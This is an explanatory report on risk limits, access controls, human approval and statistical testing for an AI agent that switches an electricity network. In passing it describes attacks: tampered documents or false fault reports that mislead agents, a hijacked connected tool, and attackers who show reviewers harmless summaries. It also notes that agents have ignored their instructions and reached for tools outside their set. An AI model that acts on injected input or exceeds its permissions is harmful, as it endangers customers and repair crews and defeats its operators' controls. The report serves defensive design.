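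| Worst result | All 400,000 customers lose supply for 12 hours while engineers visit substations | The 2,000 customers already without power and 2,000 neighbours wait three hours |
| Customer-hours lost | 4.8 million | 12,000 |

The requested agent fails because one hostile episode would cancel 48 years of benefit and cut off the hospital's supply. Its benefit is the 100,000 customer-hours it would save each year compared with an advising agent. The narrower agent's worst episode would cancel about six weeks of benefit. That episode resembles a bad cable fault, which the distributor already plans for. The distributor could reasonably call it tolerable, as long as customers with ventilators have batteries that last three hours. The narrower agent would also keep most of the benefit, because the savings came from irregular faults.

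Thapa and colleagues use the term *bounded deployment* for systems whose operator deliberately limits their authority, their connections and how far their consequences can spread. In their example of a failure, an attacker tampers with a document consulted by an AI assistant that only gives advice. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and an engineer under time pressure accepts it. The distributor should therefore put an advising agent through the same exercise and assume that a tired engineer will approve its worst plan.

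The distributor should require the agent to meet both criteria, because each covers a problem the other misses. A very accurate agent could stay within the frequency limits but fail the hostile test because it has access to every switch. A careless agent confined to a few streets could pass the hostile test but exceed the frequency limits by cutting those streets off every week.

HSE itself objects that decisions based on worst cases may bear little resemblance to reality, and can alarm the public or lead to disproportionate spending on safety. The control engineers whom distributors already employ would also fail the test, because one who turned hostile could black out 400,000 customers too.

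The comparison with staff shows that the criterion holds agents to a higher standard, and the distributor should admit this. The difference in evidence justifies the higher standard. Distributors know from long experience that engineers rarely sabotage their own networks. Engineers also work in the same room as colleagues, and a stranger cannot take control of an engineer by typing a sentence into a web form. Distributors have no comparable record for agents. If years of data showed that hostile control of such agents was very rare, the distributor could move from the worst possible case towards a likelier one, as HSE's approach allows. Until then, the hostile test is less restrictive than it may appear, because the distributor can usually pass it by narrowing the agent's permissions without giving up the agent.

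### The objection that the numbers are false precision

A limit of 5 in 10 million can look absurd because nobody has watched a switching agent for 100 years. Ziosi and colleagues caution that numerical risk scores can leave out uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. HSE warns that relying on estimates alone can lead to decisions that are not safe enough, partly because past accidents may be too few or too different to guide them.

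The objection is sound for estimates but much weaker for limits. People who set a speed limit of 30 miles an hour are choosing a rule that drivers can follow and critics can dispute, without claiming that 29 is safe and 31 is dangerous. The difficulty comes when the distributor compares a shaky estimate with its limit, and it can handle that in several ways.

The distributor can use an upper bound on the agent's error rate. It needs good grounds for believing that the rate is below the limit, but it does not need to know the exact rate. The Open University similarly explains in its teaching material that a one-in-a-million risk estimate is a ceiling on the likelihood, and that the true risk is probably lower and might be zero.

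The distributor can also work with ranges. Suppose its engineers think that the agent would cause a major outage somewhere between once in 150 years and once in 15,000 years. That range spans a factor of 100, but all of it meets a limit of once in 100 years. If the range ran from once in 30 years to once in 3,000, the agent would not meet the limit, even though the middle of the range would. The distributor might add a safety margin for mistakes in the estimate itself, requiring even the worst end of the range to be rarer than once in 200 years. The SIL bands also allow for imprecision, since each covers a factor of ten and doesn't require an estimate accurate to two digits.

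Assessors can rate risk in words instead of numbers when they have very little data. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* notes that HSE's bands of unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable apply whether or not the risk can be quantified. In 1993 HSE assessed crowd safety at Pinner Fair, a street fair near London that draws about 50,000 people, and ranked the hazards on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The organisers changed the layout and procedures, and HSE found significant improvements a year later. The distributor has far less to observe than those assessors, who had watched the rides go up and come down and could compare the fair with others like it.

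A verbal scale works only if each word has a stated meaning. Stelling and colleagues found developers using "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a risk to be expressed as "unlikely" with "high" impact. One manager may take "unlikely" to mean once in five years and another once in 500. If the distributor writes "less than once in ten years" beside "unlikely", the managers can at least discover that they disagree.

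### What a red-amber-green matrix can hide

Many organisations turn such scales into a coloured grid. The distributor's might look like this, with consequences in customer-hours lost per event:

| | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a year | Amber | Red | Red |
| Once in ten years to once a year | Green | Amber | Red |
| Less than once in ten years | Green | Green | Amber |

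The grid can mislead even though its terms are defined. The amber cell in the middle includes both a loss of 1,000 customer-hours once in ten years, which averages 100 customer-hours a year, and a loss of 100,000 customer-hours every year. The second risk is a thousand times the first.

The colours can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose an unreliable sensor causes two outages a year, each losing 2,000 customer-hours. The average loss is 4,000 customer-hours a year, and the risk is red on the grid. Suppose also that, if the agent had the access requested, someone would take hostile control of it once in 20 years, losing 4.8 million customer-hours each time. The average loss is 240,000 customer-hours a year, 60 times as much, but the risk is amber. A manager who dealt with red items first would replace the sensor and leave the agent alone.

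Adding more cells would reduce the problem but not remove it, because every cell has to cover a range and the top category usually has no upper limit. The distributor can keep the grid as a summary if it prints the estimated range of losses beside each colour and ranks the risks by those figures. It should leave the result of the hostile test out of the grid, because an intolerable outcome could be rated amber if its likelihood were guessed to be low.

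## Choosing access controls and counting what each one removes

The distributor's limit allows the agent to cause a major outage in at most one of every 2 million actions, so the controls around the agent have to stop nearly all of its dangerous mistakes. Each control works against only some dangers. A short-lived password is less useful to a thief, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending a wrong command. An engineer who approves the agent's commands doesn't see the ones a thief sends directly. The distributor can find the gaps by tracing a command's path from the agent to the switch.

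### A separate identity

The switching system first has to identify who is sending the command. The quickest arrangement is to lend the agent an engineer's login, which NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes as a common pattern. But if a breaker opens, nobody can tell from the log whether the engineer or the agent opened it. The distributor also cannot cut off the agent without locking out the engineer.

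ASD's ACSC and its partners advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys and to refuse any key missing from a register of approved agents. Many access tokens work for anyone who holds them, and people often leave them in configuration files and logs. NIST points to protocols that tie a token to a secret key, so that a thief needs both. These protocols would make a theft like the one from Drift harder.

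A separate identity for each agent shows which one sent a command, but not whose input prompted it. If a customer's fault report misleads the agent, its command still carries valid credentials.

### Least privilege and just-in-time access

*Least privilege* means giving each user or program only the permissions that its task needs. Engineers can work out what a fixed program needs from its code. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The distributor can avoid part of this problem by basing permissions on the harm it could tolerate, as it did with the narrower agent, instead of on everything the agent might find useful. If a repair needs a switch outside the narrower agent's list, the agent has to call an engineer,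 and some customers will wait longer.

Least privilege limits the damage from an honest mistake, a backdoor or an attacker. The agent can still do harm with the access it has, which in the earlier worst case meant 4,000 customers without power for three hours.

*Just-in-time access* is permission issued for one task and expiring soon after it. Suppose the narrower agent gets a ten-minute credential for each of its 300 irregular faults a year. It then holds the power to switch for 50 hours a year, or 0.6% of the time, and a stolen credential has usually expired before the thief can use it. With eight-hour credentials, the total could reach 2,400 hours, or 27% of the year. (The figures for the distributor are illustrative throughout.)

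The switching system also has to check the credential at every command. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a fictional support agent that relies on permissions granted at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses those permissions to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to billing and refunds.

Credential expiry does little to stop an attacker who works through the agent, because the agent holds its credential while it reads fault reports. The attacker might also send a false report to trigger a new credential, so the distributor should issue one only after a breaker has tripped, because nobody can fake a trip through a web form.

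### Limits on functions and values

A credential that covered every function of the switching system would allow too much. The distributor can let the agent open and close switches but not change protection settings. The distributor can also limit each command, for example by accepting only switch numbers on the list for the current fault and requiring at least a minute between commands.

A program separate from the AI has to enforce these rules. "Don't rely on the instructions you've given AI to provide the guardrails," Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told a conference in December 2026, according to MeriTalk. His company sells such controls, but agents have ignored their instructions before, which supports his advice.

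These checks are simple enough for engineers to read and test, but each one covers only a single command. For example, a street with two supplies loses power only if the agent opens both switches. The checks allow both commands because they look at the switch number, while the harm depends on the state of the network.

### What NIST has and has not finished

No finished standard yet gives operators this set of controls. The paper by Booth and colleagues opened a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). It drew more than 600 responses, and in October 2026 NIST published ten design principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Under these principles, access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current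 standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

The project will eventually produce a practice guide. For now, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI.) The original paper proposed studying uses in office work, security and software development. None involves physical equipment, so a distributor may have to adapt the guide's recommendations.

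NIST is also preparing *control overlays*, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. Two of the five proposed overlays cover agents, one for single agents and one for groups. But in late October 2026, the only draft listed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* was an outline for predictive AI, so a distributor that has to decide now must assemble its own set of controls.

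### How Microsoft controls agents on its cloud network

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the access controls that Microsoft engineers assembled for AI agents that help run a cloud network across hundreds of data centres. One wrongly configured device in that network can cause a regional outage that affects millions of users.

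An agent in this system never acts on its own authority. Each request carries a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's identity, and the circumstances, such as the incident it is working on. The system permits only what all three allow, so the agent's access is the intersection of the person's permissions and its own. Suppose an engineer may read and change router settings, while the agent may read router and server settings. When the agent works for her, it may only read router settings.

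Intersecting an agent's permissions with its user's stops a junior employee from using the agent to exceed his own permissions, which is one form of the confused deputy problem. It helps less when hostile text reaches an agent working for a senior engineer, because her permissions are broad.

The request then goes through five layers of checks, any of which can block it. The last column gives a possible equivalent for the distributor.

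| Layer | Microsoft's example | For the switching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to a security group | The agent's key must be on the register |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the tool that reaches devices | The switching system, but not the account system |
| Function | It may look up a device but not change its configuration | Open and close switches, but not remove repair tags |
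| Value | It may not enter the name of a live environment | Only switches around the fault in hand |
| Circumstances | Only during an active incident, on at most ten devices | Only after a breaker has tripped, one command a minute |

Agents may read and write in monitoring systems and in corporate and software development tools. They can only read on the core platform and on network devices, which they reach only through an intermediary. When an agent finds a fault that requires a change, it hands the job to a *playbook*, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. The playbook makes the change with its own limited permissions. Temporary access for configuration changes lasts at most eight hours. Changes to live systems need approval from several people, and an agent cannot start that process.

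Malik and colleagues report eight months of use with more than 20 agents and more than 60 playbooks. They recorded no unauthorised writes, and the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day at the reported 450 daily agent operations. They also let the team that runs each tool write its access rules, and the typical time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8.

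All six authors work for Microsoft, and these figures are their own. They do not explain how they would have detected a successful attempt. Apart from the statistical limits of an eight-month record, the absence of unauthorised writes suggests that the access controls worked, but it is not evidence that the agents made good decisions, because the rules already barred them from writing to core systems. The controls were necessary, because the agents regularly tried to use tools outside their assigned set.

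Malik and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The person who delegates a task must have an active session, which makes work outside office hours difficult, although a control room with engineers on duty all night would avoid this. The checks on values match text patterns, so they cannot express every rule that depends on meaning. The system does not fully handle agents that act on each other's output. The teams that write the rules may lack the security expertise to write them well.

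The distributor could copy most of this design, but playbooks fit its needs only partly. It wants an agent for the 300 faults a year that its fixed program cannot handle, and nobody can write a complete playbook for an unforeseen fault. Its engineers could write smaller playbooks, such as "open this switch and confirm that it opened" or "move this section to a neighbouring circuit if the cable can carry the load". The agent would choose which to run and in what order. Engineers could test each small playbook thoroughly, but not every sequence the agent might run.

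Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone have tried a looser arrangement, in which AI models read contracts and draft the rules for who may access a network. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes the checks before a drafted rule takes effect: a dry run, human approval for high-risk identity changes, a controlled rollout, and tests with deliberately conflicting or incomplete data. A Vodafone manager says an agent now does in less than a day work that took an engineer several weeks. This was a proof of concept, and his claim is about speed, not errors. The dry run is still worth borrowing, since the distributor could test each switching plan on a simulated network before using it on the real one.

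### Actions that are permitted but wrong

Suppose the agent misreads a fault report and places the damage at the north end of a street when it is at the south end. It sends a command to close a switch on its list, under its own identity and with a fresh credential, more than a minute after its last command. Every check passes, and current flows into the damaged cable. Using a playbook would lead to the same result if the agent gave it the wrong location.

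Access control cannot prevent this, because it determines only whether the agent may take an action, and this action was permitted. Tighter permissions would have saved PocketOS's database, because that agent's task did not require deleting live data. The switching agent's task does require closing switches, so the distributor also needs an engineer or a device to check the action against the state of the network.

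### How well people check an agent's work

Human approval is the most common check of this kind. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, since an agent that makes this decision can skip the check.

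Research gives little reason to expect approvers to catch nearly everything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People given an ordinary step-by-step record of the agent's work missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a separate study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults.

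These errors resemble *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. An attacker can exploit this bias. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attackers to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries or wear them down with requests.

A separate weakness is *approval fatigue*, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These figures don't give a failure rate for approval, because mistakes that approvers catch go unreported.

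Even attentive reviewers disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. The paper also models how attention falls as requests accumulate, but its fatigue results are calculated rather than observed in people. Anthropic and Perplexity have told NIST that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. The warning is plausible and widely shared, but direct measurements are scarce.

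None of these studies involved control engineers, who may well do better because they train for years and know that a wrong command can kill a colleague. But their task would be unusually monotonous. If the agent proposed ten dangerous commands among 20,000 in a year, an approver would see one about every five weeks, after roughly 2,000 harmless ones.

To make the approver's job easier, the distributor's screen should show the effect of a command, such as the number of customers it would cut off and the load on each cable. Those figures should come from a conventional program that reads the network's sensors, because an agent that has misunderstood a fault will also describe it wrongly in its summary. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers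 between tasks and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from the output. By that rule, the control-room manager who asked for the agent, and whose results depend on fast repairs, should not approve its commands.

Checking also takes time. With 2,000 customers waiting in each of 300 irregular faults, every minute an approver spends on each fault adds 10,000 customer-hours of outage a year. The agent was expected to save 100,000 customer-hours a year compared with an agent that only advises. Two minutes of checking per fault would reduce that saving to 80,000, and ten minutes would eliminate it.

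### Whether there are enough people to approve

US officials disagree about whether constant human involvement is realistic. At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he would rather let agents work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, but would not give an agent his own privileges.

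The two may differ less than they seem to, because a person can oversee an agent without approving every step. Neither gave figures on workload or missed errors, so the distributor has to estimate its own. Suppose a storm causes 40 irregular faults in ten hours, and each needs four commands. An engineer who approves every command gets a request about every four minutes while also directing repair crews. If she approves one complete plan for each fault, she gets a request every 15 minutes.

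NIST mentions approved "flight plans" of this kind as a possible remedy for fatigue. The distributor would need a program that compares each command with the approved plan and blocks any that departs from it. The approval would also need to expire quickly, because a plan that was safe at midnight may overload a cable ten minutes later.

Another way to save attention is to send only some actions to a person. Microsoft argued in its response to NIST for escalating only high-impact or uncertain ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. How much review this saves depends on how well the system picks out doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, which is far below what a distributor could accept, people had to review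 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Across 20,000 actions, that is a difference of about 1,900 reviews.

Phogat's rule is right for switching at present, because an agent has no record that would justify leaving it unsupervised. Rojas's objection is also sound. If the distributor cannot staff approval properly, it should leave the approver out of the risk calculation instead of counting someone who approves every request overnight as a safeguard.

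### Interlocks

An interlock checks the state of the network and is not subject to fatigue. Before each command, it could calculate how many customers would lose supply and block the command if the number were too high. It would catch an agent disconnecting both supplies to a street, which a check on switch numbers would miss. The calculation would take a fraction of a second, so it would not delay repairs.

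The device enforces only the rules engineers thought to write. The share of dangerous commands it stops therefore depends on both how often it works when needed and how many of those commands its rules cover. The safety integrity level a supplier quotes describes only the first. A device that fails once in 5,000 attempts still stops only about 90 in 100 dangerous commands if its rules cover only 90 of them.

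An interlock also depends on its data. If a crew forgets to place a repair tag, or a sensor shows an open switch as closed, even a perfectly reliable interlock will allow a command it should block.

### One-way data flow

After a switch moves, the agent needs to receive the result. CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfers out of the operational technology (OT) network, through audited holding areas. Engineers can enforce the direction physically with a *data diode*, which has a transmitter on the OT side and only a receiver on the other. Someone who takes over the agent then can't use that link to reach the switches.

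The diode is the strongest protection on this list for an agent that only advises, because the agent cannot send a command. An engineer may still follow bad advice, and an attacker may still steal the network data once it is outside.

An agent that acts cannot have complete one-way isolation, because its commands must travel inwards. The distributor can keep the outward link one-way and add a separate inward channel that accepts only a playbook number, a switch number and an approval code. An attacker could still misuse that channel, but could not use it to send a program or a paragraph of text. The distributor should count the lost isolation when it compares the acting agent with the adviser.

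### Calculating the credit

The limit on major outages applies to commands that take effect, so the agent may propose dangerous commands more often than that if other safeguards stop them. Suppose the approver catches 9 in 10 commands that would cause a major outage, and the interlock stops 99 in 100. One in ten gets past the approver, and one in a hundred of those gets past the interlock. Only one in 1,000 takes effect:

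0.0000005 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.0005

The agent may therefore propose such a command in 5 of every 10,000 actions, or ten times a year. This requirement is much more useful than one in 2 million, because the distributor might be able to test it on a simulator.

Now suppose that the approver sees only the agent's own summary and catches half of the dangerous commands:

0.0000005 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.0001

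The limit for the agent falls to 1 in 10,000. The model and the interlock have not changed, but the agent has to be five times as accurate because the approver has a worse screen.

Both calculations multiply the two failure rates, which is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Safeguards often share a weakness. Suppose the interlock misses 100 of 10,000 dangerous commands, 50 of them because the network diagram is out of date. The approver looks at the same diagram, so he misses those 50 too. He catches 9 in 10 of the other 50 and misses five. In total, 55 commands take effect, compared with ten if the failures were independent.

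| Assumption about the approver | Dangerous commands that take effect | Limit for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 9 in 10, independently of the interlock | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Catches half, independently of the interlock | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Catches 9 in 10, but shares the faulty diagram | 1 in 182 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Catches nothing that the interlock misses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |

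The shared diagram adds slightly more risk than an approver who misses half of everything. The distributor can reduce this risk by giving the interlock and the approver different data sources, for instance by having a crew confirm a switch's position by telephone. Until it has evidence that the safeguards fail independently, it should use the last row.

The same caution applies to a second AI agent that checks the first. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. If both agents run on the same model, they may misread a fault report in the same way, and one malicious instruction in their input may mislead both.

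The multiplication does not hold against an attacker, who can look for a command the interlock allows and have the agent describe it as routine. So in the hostile test, the distributor should give no credit to an approver who relies on the agent's summary.

Narrowing the agent's permissions also does more than a better approver would to keep ordinary errors within the limit. The narrower agent can reach too few customers to cause a major outage, so the limit of one harmful command a year applies instead. With four commands for each of 300 faults, it sends 1,200 commands a year. If the interlock stopped 99 in 100 harmful commands and the approver stopped none of the rest, one in 12 of the agent's proposed commands could be harmful and it would still meet the limit. An interlock may recognise small outages less reliably than large ones, but even if it stopped only 80 in 100, the allowable rate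 would be one in 240, which is far easier to meet than one in 10,000.

The repair crews' limit does not relax in this way, so the distributor still needs the interlock that reads the repair tags.

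## What testing can show before access is granted

If the distributor counts only the interlock as a safeguard, the agent its manager requested may propose a command that would cause a major outage in at most one of every 20,000 actions. To check this, the distributor can give the agent thousands of tasks on a simulator and count the dangerous proposals. The count is useful only if the test is long enough and resembles the real work. (The distributor's figures remain illustrative.)

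### How many clean actions are enough

Suppose the agent gets through *n* test actions without a dangerous proposal. It may be reliable, or it may have been lucky. If each action has a chance *p* of being dangerous, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The distributor wants the value of *p* at which a clean run becomes too unlikely to believe, and statisticians usually draw that line at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

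Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean actions, the distributor can be 95% confident that the agent's rate of dangerous proposals is below one in 100. The 95% means an agent with a rate of exactly one in 100 would complete 300 actions cleanly only about one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

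Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule gives an upper limit rather than an estimate, so a side effect that nobody saw can be listed at a frequency well above its true one.

For the agent as requested, the length of the test depends on which safeguards the distributor counts:

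| Safeguards counted | Dangerous proposals allowed | Clean actions needed | Time at 20,000 actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2 million | 6 million | 300 years |
| Interlock | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 3 years |
| Interlock, and an approver who catches half | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 18 months |
| Interlock, and an approver who catches 9 in 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | About four months |

A careful approver therefore shortens the test by a factor of ten, so the distributor has a strong incentive to assume that its approvers are careful. The distributor should plan for a test of 60,000 actions until it has measured how many mistakes they catch.

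No test of the agent could show that it meets the limit for repair crews, one death in 100 million actions, because that would take 300 million actions without a death. The distributor can instead test the interlock that reads the repair tags. The interlock is allowed to fail in at most one of every 5,000 attempts to close a switch onto a crew, so engineers need 15,000 attempts without a failure. At one attempt every ten seconds, a test bench would finish in two days. A test this short checks the interlock's logic but not how its parts will age.

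### What has to be true of the test

The 60,000 actions have to be separate trials. If the engineers build 500 network situations and run each one 120 times, the distributor has only about 500 trials for detecting misreadings, because an agent that misreads a situation will probably misread it every time. A test with no mistakes then shows that the agent mishandles fewer than one situation in 167.

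The trials also have to reflect the conditions of real use. The rule of three applies to subgroups as well as to the whole, and drug companies use it this way for different ages and sexes. If 600 of the 60,000 actions take place in simulated storms, the ceiling for storms is one in 200, no matter how well the agent does in calm weather. The distributor most wants the agent's help in storms, so it should simulate them far more often than they occur and report those results separately.

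The system must stay the same throughout testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble. An engineer who changes one rung of ladder logic can at least see what else the rung affects. Nobody can see what else retraining a model affects, so the count of clean actions has to restart from zero. The same applies when the agent gets new instructions or tools.

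Frequent model replacement seriously limits what tests in live service can show. If the developer replaces the model every month, each version completes about 1,700 actions, and a month without failures shows only that that version's failure rate is below one in 550.

Finally, a test can count only the dangerous proposals that are recognised as dangerous. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the program that judges the agent's proposals misses half of the dangerous ones, then after 60,000 apparently clean actions the ceiling on the rate of dangerous proposals is one in 10,000 instead of one in 20,000. The distributor can measure how many the program misses by slipping known dangerous commands into the test and counting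 how many it flags.

### Bad agents that pass and good agents that fail

An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 60,000-action test. If the vendor submits ten versions, each exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The distributor should therefore record every attempt. It should also use new scenarios each time, because a vendor that has seen the old ones can adjust the agent to fit them.

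The opposite mistake, failing an agent that is safe enough, is more common. An agent that proposes a dangerous command once in 40,000 actions, half the acceptable rate, would still fail the test 78% of the time, because a single dangerous proposal is enough to fail it.

A longer test that allows a few mistakes is fairer, but it takes ten times as many actions. In 600,000 actions, an agent at the limit would make 30 dangerous proposals on average, and would make 20 or fewer less than 5% of the time. If the test allows up to 20, it is as strict on bad agents as before, but the agent that is twice as good as necessary passes 92% of the time. The engineers have to set the length of the test beforehand, because a team that keeps extending it until the results look right will eventually approve a bad agent.

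### Reading Microsoft's record

The same arithmetic helps interpret Microsoft's eight months with AI agents on its cloud network. Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised writes, which is evidence about the access rules, not the agents' judgement.

The record is fairly short even as a test of those rules. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. By the rule of three, the chance that a detected attempt succeeds could be as high as 6%. The attempts may also have been easy to block.

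Malik and colleagues also count 1,474 runs of the playbooks that make changes on the agents' behalf. If none had failed, the failure rate would be below about 0.2%, or one in 490. But they do not state how many failed, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on that rate.

A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), suggests that some did fail. It reports that the system automatically reversed its changes in "a small percentage" of attempts and acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, but it doesn't say whether these include the 1,474 runs. It also reports that no unnecessary action affected customers. That is encouraging, but the paper doesn't give the number of cases, and no harm in 100 cases would be much weaker evidence of safety than no harm in 100,000.

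### Why very high reliability is so hard to prove

Engineers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running together would still take an average of 114 years to produce one. The international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

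Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the limit, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command system under test, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

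However, Butler and Finelli also found that the required testing time falls if a system acts rarely in service but engineers can test each action quickly. A flight computer takes ten readings a second, so testing it this way would save little time. The switching agent takes between two and three actions an hour. If the simulator needs 30 seconds for each one, it can test 60,000 actions in three weeks. A hundred simulators could test 6 million in the same time, which would replace 300 years of live service.

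That result is too good to accept without question. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are correct. The distributor's simulator might leave out corroded switches, mistyped crew notes or sensors that freeze. After 6 million clean actions, the chance that the simulator is wrong about something important is far greater than one in 2 million, and running it for longer would not reduce that chance.

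Littlewood and Strigini argue that the lowest failure rate a test can show depends on the system and on what evidence people can feasibly collect. They therefore reject the conclusion, which some readers drew from the 1993 paper, that no test can show a rate below about one in 10,000 or 100,000. The limit for a small interlock is very different from the limit for a language model.

### Adding earlier evidence

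The rule of three ignores everything the distributor knew before the test. *Bayesian* methods start with a stated belief about the failure rate and revise it as results arrive. In a version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula that counts actions instead of hours, the chance that the next *m* actions are clean after *n* clean ones is:

((*b* + *n*) / (*b* + *n* + *m*))ᵃ

*a* and *b* represent the earlier belief. Someone who starts with no opinion can set *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, which reduces the formula to *n* / (*n* + *m*). After 60,000 clean actions, the chance of a clean first year of 20,000 actions is then 60,000 / 80,000, or 75%. Even though the agent has passed, the distributor still faces about a one in four chance of at least one dangerous proposal in the first year, although the interlock would stop most such proposals.

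If *a* stays at 1, *b* works like a count of clean actions the distributor has already seen. Suppose another distributor has recorded 80,000 clean actions with the same agent on a different network. The engineers might decide that each counts as a quarter of an action on their own network, and set *b* to 20,000. They would then need only 40,000 clean actions of their own.

The arithmetic is correct, but "a quarter" is a judgement. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, or how much a good record with one should raise confidence in another. A vendor would argue for more than a quarter. At three quarters, *b* would be 60,000 and the agent would need no test. The distributor should therefore repeat the calculation with a sceptical value, and treat any approval that depends on the generous one as based on opinion.

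A vendor's general reputation is weaker evidence than buyers tend to assume. If its last four agents all stayed within their limits, and the distributor had no other information, the chance that the next one will too would be (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or five in six. A one-in-six chance that an agent will exceed its limits is much too high for privileged access. Even this estimate holds only if the new agent is comparable to the previous four.

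Earlier evidence is worth more for the interlock than for a language model. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice is mainly evidence that a program contains no faults, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. Engineers who have read every rule in a small interlock and tested the combinations can reasonably conclude that its logic is very likely faultless, but nobody can conclude that about a language model.

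### Why a failed attack proves less than a clean run

A *red team* is a group of specialists who attack a system at its owner's request. Suppose a red team sends the agent 3,000 misleading fault reports and none makes it open a breaker. The rule of three gives a ceiling of one success in 1,000 only for reports like the ones the team wrote, and a real attacker may think of something the team did not.

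A successful attack shows that a weakness exists. The value of an unsuccessful one as evidence depends on who tried and how hard. Two contractors who spend three days trying published attacks and a team that spends two months with the design documents may both report finding nothing. The distributor should therefore ask testers for their hours, their experience with similar systems, the information they had and the approaches they abandoned.

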